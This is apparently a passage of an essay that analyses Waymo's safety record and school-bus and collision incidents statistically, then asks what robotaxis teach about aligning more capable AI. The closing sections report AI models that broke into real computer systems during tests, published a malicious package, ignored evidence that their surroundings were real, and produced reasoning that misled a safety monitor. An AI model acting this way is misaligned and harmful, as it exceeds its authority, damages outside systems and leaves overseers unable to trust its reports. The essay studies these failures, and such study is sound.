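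This agreement is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the streets where they operate. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The IIHS researchers also warn that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). A car that crashes less often than the average driver can still fall short of the careful driver in the British standard.

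### Few crashes and repeated violations

A good crash record doesn't show that a car obeys the rules. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the case in Atlanta that started the first school-bus investigation. The car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus. It then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off, and along the whole length of the other side. Nobody was hurt, so the crash figures don't include the incident.

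Most violations injure no one. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 1,000 school buses a year, and one pass in 10,000 hits a child. The fleet would hit a child about once in ten years, and until then its injury record at school buses would look perfect. Crash totals can also hide a fault that injures people. If Waymo's cars had injured five more people at school buses, the overall reduction in crashes would still round to 82%, because the cars avoid so many ordinary collisions at junctions.

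It is unclear whether Waymo's cars handle school buses worse than human drivers do. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* gives a rough estimate that they commit perhaps ten times as many violations, while Waymo says it is confident that they do better than people. Waymo does better in a comparison with national figures. Americans make an estimated 42 million illegal passes a year over about 3.3 trillion miles, or about 13 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have illegally passed about 270 stopped buses over the 21 million miles Waymo had driven in Austin by June 2026. Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

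This comparison is crude too. It matches an estimate of all illegal passes in the country with only the passes that one district documented, and many of the miles driven nationally are on freeways, where no school bus stops. The count also depends on how violations are detected. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras, while in Atlanta someone has to see the car pass illegally.

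Only about 2% of the human drivers caught by the Austin cameras are caught again. A driver can learn from a ticket, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software and will repeat a mistake until engineers correct it. Koopman suggests that states adopt something like licence points for driverless cars, so that repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating its cars in the conditions where those violations happen.

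### What a record without deaths can show

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. If a car's true death rate is *r* per mile, and deaths occur independently, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, we can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its true rate is below 3/*n*.

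The American road death rate was about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024 and has been falling. To show that its cars have a lower rate, a company would need 250 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000012) without a death. The companies' reports contained no fatal crashes in the period that the IIHS studied. But for Waymo's 50 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate is 6 per 100 million miles, five times the national rate, so its cars could be much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous.

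If a fleet drove 271.3 million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on its death rate would fall to 1.1 per 100 million miles. One death would raise the limit to about 1.7, and the fleet would then need a total of nearly 400 million miles to get it below the national rate of 1.2. The national rate includes driving on freeways and country roads, so it isn't quite the right target for a city taxi.

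Serious injuries are common enough to support a firmer conclusion. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three could be a lucky result, but if the true average were above about eight, three or fewer such crashes would occur less than 5% of the time.

### A new driver with every update

These calculations treat all the miles as if one driver had driven them, but Waymo keeps changing the software. For example, the school-bus fault affected software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Koopman argues that if the bad behaviour was new that autumn, the earlier miles came from different software and plainly did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses.

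Those two releases were 11 weeks apart, and the fleet drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. If only those 22 million miles counted, a record with no deaths would put the upper limit on the death rate at about 14 per 100 million miles, 11 times the national rate. Waymo's cars now drive about four million miles a week, judging by its totals for March and June 2026. At that pace, they would still have to run unchanged software for more than a year to reach 250 million miles.

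Miles driven before an update should still count for something, since the update leaves most of a car's behaviour unchanged, but how much is a matter of judgement. If each old mile counts as a tenth of a new one, 271 million old miles count as 27 million. A larger fleet collects evidence faster. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, which would drive 250 million miles in about three months. The larger fleet would also repeat any new fault five times as often before anyone noticed it.

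Engineers call an unwanted change of this kind a regression. Their main defence is to rerun a library of old situations after every software change. The formula 3/*n* is much more helpful here, because *n* can be the number of encounters instead of miles. If the new software stays stopped at all 3,000 simulated school buses, its true failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, provided the simulated buses resemble real ones.

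The test library covers only what somebody thought to include, and regressions often come from combinations of behaviours. Waymo's new prediction software exposed an old error in its priorities, so testing either one alone might have found nothing. Fifty behaviours form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, too many for engineers to think through one by one.

Companies can also send a new release to a few cars first. Waymo did this with the August software, which reached most of the fleet only in mid-September. If a fault appears once in a million miles and a tenth of today's fleet runs the software for a week, those cars would cover 400,000 miles, with a 33% chance that the fault appears at least once. Someone would also have to recognise it as a fault, which is harder when nothing has crashed. In its first school-bus investigation, NHTSA reasoned that the fleet had driven so many miles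 that it had very likely passed other buses before the one in Atlanta.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing, dates that update to 17 November 2025. It also reports that the filing lists eight traffic citations from the Austin school district but keeps the total number of incidents confidential. A recall query does not establish that the fix failed, but it can lead to a new or wider recall.

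Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. This is compatible with the regulator's statement, because most of the later incidents may have happened during the winter.

The word "most" doesn't show whether the fix helped unless we also know the total or the number of buses the cars met. Suppose the cars passed 20 buses over 24 million miles before the fix and 30 over 90 million miles after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the rate fell by 60%, from 0.83 per million miles to 0.33. The earlier count may also be too low, because fewer people were watching for Waymos at school buses before the first reports in September 2025. If so, the fix helped more than the counts suggest.

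In a memo of 20 November 2025, the Austin district complained of five violations since a letter from Waymo on 5 November. Some of these may not be evidence against the fix, because the cars were still receiving the update until 17 November and may have been running the old software. The violation of 12 January 2026 is harder to explain this way, and NTSB investigators list another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

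A fix can fail because several causes produce the same behaviour and it addresses only some of them. Waymo changed its cars' priorities, but that could not have corrected the remote assistant's wrong answer on 12 January. A fix can also work only in situations like the ones engineers studied. A car that stays behind a bus on a straight road may still misread a bus it approaches from a side street. Finally, a later release can undo a fix. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after several updates, and outsiders can't tell which of these explanations applies there either.

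If Waymo's statement about citations is complete, something has probably improved. Suppose the eight Austin citations came over about five months of school term. There have been roughly five more months of term since March, and if nothing had changed, the chance of no citations in that time would be e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. But a record of no citations is still compatible with a true average of up to three over that period. If only a third of violations lead to a citation, that would mean an average of up to nine illegal passes.

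The cameras on the buses could provide better evidence. If they recorded every Waymo that met a stopped bus, the district could publish how many waited and how many drove on, with the same counts for human drivers. With 100 encounters a day, 30 school days without a violation would show a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. The count would have to restart after any update that might affect how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo could also show the regulator that its current software responds correctly in a replay of every known incident, including those that began when the car asked a remote assistant a question.

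Koopman proposes a federal road test that includes school buses, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. The test would keep clearly incapable cars off the road, though passing it would not prove a car safe. It would also give the regulator firmer grounds for a recall if a car passed and later broke the rules it was tested on.

### Two yardsticks for one collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned the corner. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour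 (27 km/h) where the limit was 25. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles per hour before it hit her. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Waymo's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so an impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. If the model is right, the car's fast reaction may have prevented a serious injury.

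The model starts the imaginary human driver at the same speed as the car, so it compares only how well they respond once the child is visible. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that a careful and competent driver would already have slowed down. A child stepping out between cars is ordinary when parents are dropping off their children. Koopman makes the same objection about a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a careful driver who noticed someone in a parked car might have slowed or moved over.

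In Santa Monica, the Waymo would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going at 15 miles per hour instead of 17 and had braked just as hard when she appeared at the same distance. At constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 miles per hour to 6, as the Waymo did, takes 17² − 6², or 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 takes 15², or 225. The collision happened about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a zone where the limit was 15.

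By the same method, the human driver's slowing from 17 to 14 miles per hour takes 93 units, enough to stop from nearly 10. The true figure is somewhat higher, because a slower car also covers less ground before the driver reacts. So an attentive person driving at 10 miles per hour would not have hit the girl, even with slower reactions than the car's. Over 200 metres of road beside a school, driving at 15 miles per hour instead of 17 adds about 3.5 seconds to the trip, and driving at 10 adds about 18.

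NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened investigation PE26001 into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the time of day, the school and the children nearby, a question Waymo's model leaves out. The agency is also examining how the cars are meant to behave in and around school zones and what this one did after the impact. The summary mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, which a careful driver would have taken as reasons to slow down.

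Both yardsticks are useful. A company that used only the first could reduce injuries by making its cars react faster, but would have no reason to make them slow down for a child they can't yet detect. The second is harder to apply, because people disagree about how slowly a careful driver would go, and collisions look avoidable in hindsight. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports, so a company's written summary is a poor substitute for video. Waymo's video would let other people judge whether 17 miles per hour was reasonable on that street that morning.

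## What these deployments suggest about aligning more capable AI

People have used self-driving cars and home robots as evidence both for and against optimism about more capable AI. On the optimistic side, Russell predicted in 2016 that makers would get human values right, because a single robot cooking a cat would put the domestic robot industry out of business.

### What commercial pressure fixed

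The prediction can't be tested on home robots yet, because hardly any general-purpose ones work in customers' homes. But the robotaxi industry offers a test, and it has survived incidents much worse than a robot cooking a cat. Uber's test car killed a woman in 2018, and Cruise's car dragged another in 2023. California's regulator, rather than a loss of customers, first took Cruise's driverless cars off the road. Cruise later closed, but Waymo kept growing.

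Commercial pressure probably helps when the company bears the losses from a failure. Waymo owns its cars and loses money and goodwill when one crashes. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers. Waymo also had a business reason to make timid cars more assertive. It began some repairs before anyone outside the company forced it to. Waymo told NHTSA that its own monitoring found the first known school-bus violation, for which the police issued no citation. According to another filing with NHTSA, a Waymo safety committee twice restricted freeway driving in spring 2026 because of closed lanes.

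| Problem | Who bore most of the risk or nuisance | Who brought about the change |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars were too timid | Passengers and the drivers behind | Waymo |
| Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs | People crossing the road | NHTSA |
| Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses | Children | Waymo, though NHTSA is examining whether the fix worked |
| Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes | Road workers | Waymo at first, then California |

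In Russell's example, the cat belongs to the person who bought the robot, but road workers and children at a bus stop are not the company's customers. Tesla's customers had turned on the rolling stops themselves. Rivers counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026, and Waymo kept offering freeway rides until California intervened.

A defender of Russell could reply that regulators are part of the commercial pressure. Potter reports that Waymo gave up freeway rides in every market after California's ban. Losing that business gives the company a strong reason to fix the fault. The reply is fair, but it makes the prediction depend on a regulator willing to act.

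With more capable AI, the wish for a pleasant product has worked against alignment at least once. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, described training two versions of a model called Claude Mythos 5. It trained the first partly on tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. It trained the second without these tasks and penalised it for asking users unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably made the model less aligned. At the time, it had only weak evidence that the tasks helped, while its staff noticed the difference in usability every day.

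Another of Russell's expectations has held up better. In Scientific American he wrote that machines would learn about human values from the vast written and filmed record of what people do and how others react. Language models have done this, which is why a robot can now recognise that bleach doesn't belong in a lemonade bottle. But a model can describe a value correctly and still not act on it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and later rationalised doing it in a simulated business.

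### Rare situations

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance (2022) argues that self-driving cars took so long because researchers judge most AI by its average performance, while a car has to match how rarely people make fatal mistakes. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. Vance compares this with a text-generating system that still failed about three times in 100,000 after researchers had worked hard to make it reliable.

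The number of decisions per mile is a guess, and people replying to Vance point out that a driver can correct most wrong decisions with the next one. Engineers have also spent a century designing roads and cars to allow for human mistakes. Still, the same arithmetic shows how much the cars have improved since 2022, when Vance described them as stuck in testing. Waymo's cars have had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 271.3 million miles, or about one such crash per 9 billion decisions. For human drivers on the same streets, the figure would be about one per 470 million.

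Counting failures per decision can also hide a serious fault. From 1 October to 9 November, Waymo's fleet drove roughly 23 million miles, or 2.3 billion decisions. Eleven closed-lane incidents amount to one in about 200 million decisions, which sounds excellent. But if the cars came across only 1,000 closed lanes (an invented figure), they failed at about one in 90 of them.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has a similar explanation for the slow progress. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that Waymo had given him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. He calls the work since then a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much effort as the one before. Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. Karpathy also thinks the cars look more independent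 than they are, because companies have moved the human helpers "to somewhere where you can't see them". He admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's operation, but Koopman's account of remote assistance supports him.

Karpathy expects the same slow progress wherever mistakes have serious consequences, including in software that holds people's private records. AI agents could make the problem worse by working so fast. Patel says human drivers average one mistake every seven years, presumably meaning one that causes a crash. If an AI agent made one serious mistake per seven years of human work, but worked ten times as fast as a person and ran as 1,000 copies, the copies would together make a serious mistake about every six hours.

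Patel objected that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide with little extra work. An AI trained on text about roadworks may not need thousands of recordings of cones. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, because these models still have many gaps.

A different objection is that some of the worst faults seem to have occurred in common situations. Stopped school buses are common on weekday mornings, and recognising them more accurately would not have corrected Waymo's wrong priority.

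### Fixing problems one at a time

Some people who write about AI safety take the argument about rare events further and conclude that fixing problems as they arise can't make a system safe. Consider an insurer that faces a $1 million fire every year, a $10 million fire every ten years, and so on up to a $10 billion fire every 10,000 years. Each of the five sizes adds $1 million a year to its average losses. If the insurer learns to prevent the two smallest kinds, it eliminates 99% of the fires but only 40% of the expected losses. It will then go about 90 years, on average, before the next fire, and may easily believe that it has solved the problem.

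Driving doesn't fit this pattern well. The harm from one failure rarely extends beyond the people at the scene, so a company that fixes the common causes of crashes removes most of the harm, as Waymo's record shows. A fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars, but they would still crash one at a time, and the company could stop the fleet after the first few. With more capable AI, the largest possible loss could be far greater than the losses before it. Vance worries about such a loss, because commercial engineering might produce AI systems that appear safe and nearly always are, but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

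### Cummings's lessons

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, draws five lessons for AI in general. She argues that driving software and language models are alike because both make statistical guesses based on their training data.

One lesson is that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it is harder to find. The school-bus fault, for example, lay unnoticed in Waymo's priorities until an update exposed it. Two other lessons are that AI's failures are hard to predict and that it copes badly with uncertainty. In June 2022 a Cruise car turning left predicted that an oncoming Prius was about to turn, though the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the junction and the Prius hit it.

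Cummings also argues that maintaining an AI system matters as much as building it, because the world changes and the model goes out of date. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the rear was, and had rejected lidar data that showed the true position. But the updates that keep a system current can also introduce new faults, as Waymo's experience shows. Language models have the same problem. Claude Mythos 5 had a worse average score than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests for one kind of biased reasoning, though the two models released after Mythos 5 did better than both.

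Her last lesson is that a machine can behave safely by its own standards and still cause trouble for everyone else. For example, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and trapped a driver among them. AI agents could plausibly cause similar trouble if thousands of them sent the same query to one hospital or tax office.

One of her claims no longer holds for Waymo. In 2023 self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but later data show that Waymo's cars have fewer. This doesn't weaken her argument that agencies should hire people who understand the technology and set limits on where companies may use it. California's freeway ban is one such limit, and it was easy to write because everyone knows what a freeway is. An equivalent limit is much harder to define for a language model that can write software, send messages and spend money.

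### Whether driving is too narrow a task

Other people doubt that cars can teach us much about alignment. They think a car mainly has to reach its destination without hitting anything, which takes good sensors and forecasts but no deep understanding of human values. Karpathy calls driving just one of thousands of things that people do. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, instead describes self-driving cars as a present-day case where alignment matters. Its example is that an AI should not crash a car to collect data about crashes.

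That example is weak, since no robotaxi is known to have done anything like it. A stronger one is how to divide risk between a cyclist and a passenger, which better sensors can't settle. Driving also raises whom a machine should obey and what it should do when its rules conflict, so it tests a large part of the alignment problem, though not the part about machines that pursue goals nobody gave them or try to influence the people who supervise them. A general-purpose home robot would be a broader test than a car, because a family can ask it for almost anything, but too few are in use to learn from.

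### How cars differ from more capable AI

A self-driving car's failures usually happen in public. Road workers can see a robotaxi drive between their cones, and NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report of a single incident. An AI agent's mistakes may appear only in records that nobody reads. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, by searching about 141,000 records, it had found three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, because the search had missed some of the tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

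Faulty software is also easier to fix in cars. Waymo owns its fleet and sent the school-bus update to every affected car in less than two weeks. An AI company can replace a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back one that other people have downloaded. The effects of an agent's actions can also spread quickly. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, although it was online for less than an hour.

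A self-driving car can do little except steer, accelerate, brake and signal, and it can often stop when a situation is unclear. Companies can restrict other AI in a similar way. When Vance worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, people had to approve every line of dialogue in advance, and the language model could not generate any text. That works for taking food orders, but people want more capable AI because it can do things that nobody has scripted.

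Finally, a car's planner has a cost function that covers delay, comfort and collisions, and doesn't reward it for looking safer than it is. Cruise's staff left the dragging out of a report, but the car's cameras had recorded it. A language model, however, might detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic warns that this could make testing harder as models improve.

All these differences make more capable AI harder to align than cars. They therefore weaken the most encouraging lesson from self-driving cars, that a company can reach a very good crash record by finding and fixing one fault after another. That worked partly because the faults were visible and limited. The less encouraging lessons still apply. If updates exposed old errors and repairs failed to hold even in cars, the same will probably happen in systems that are harder to inspect. However, more capable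 AI may understand unfamiliar situations better, as Patel suggested, and so make fewer mistakes out of ignorance.

More capable AI also needs outside scrutiny. Anthropic has invited METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the four cases for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and staff. In this, Anthropic has been more open than Waymo was about some of its videos. But METR needed Anthropic's agreement to investigate, whereas NHTSA could open an investigation without Waymo's.

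### Ignoring the signs

In Anthropic's four cases, as in the freeway closures, machines carried on with their tasks despite signs that should have stopped them, and testing before release had not revealed the problem. Waymo's cars drove past closure signs and between cones. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic initially thought the models had simply mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it concluded that they had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything.

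The comparison is weaker than it looks because the cars may never have registered the signs. Waymo said in its filing that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp closures, but it left open what happened in the Bay Area. The flood is a closer match because Waymo told NHTSA that the car had detected the water.

Anthropic could investigate Claude Mythos 5 further by restarting it partway through the test and making it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier part of the test. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, which suggests that being in the middle of the task had distorted the model's judgement.

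Waymo's engineers could try something similar by replaying a closure with more cones and brighter signs until the car stops. If the software labelled the lane closed and the car still drove on, the fault would be in its priorities. Waymo has not said whether it has done this.

A biased estimate of the probability of harm is harder to correct than a wrong weight on harm. Suppose real harm counts 100 times as much as finishing the task, so a machine should stop when the probability of harm is above 1%. If the evidence supports a probability of 50%, a machine that estimates it without bias will stop. If pursuing the task biases the estimate down to 0.5%, the machine will carry on. Engineers could make harm count 500 times as much, which lowers the threshold to 0.2%, but that won't help if the bias then pushes the estimate down to 0.1%. A planner that receives its probabilities from a separate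 prediction module is less exposed to this bias. An end-to-end driving network could have it, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that it caused the closed-lane incidents.

The models also differed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, but assumed the exercise covered it because the fictional target had the same name. That is a mistake about authority, more like a self-driving car obeying a prankster in a yellow jacket than one missing a sign. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns.

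A car's software can pass a wrong label from one part to another, but it doesn't produce arguments for the label. Claude Mythos 5 produced arguments in its reasoning that misled an AI monitor Anthropic uses to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about half of the model's actions when it couldn't read the reasoning, but only about 1% when it could.

Anthropic later recreated a similar situation in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right, so the result doesn't show how they would act on real systems. Engineers who replay a freeway closure in simulation don't have this problem, because the car's decision to drive between the cones doesn't depend on a belief that they are simulated.
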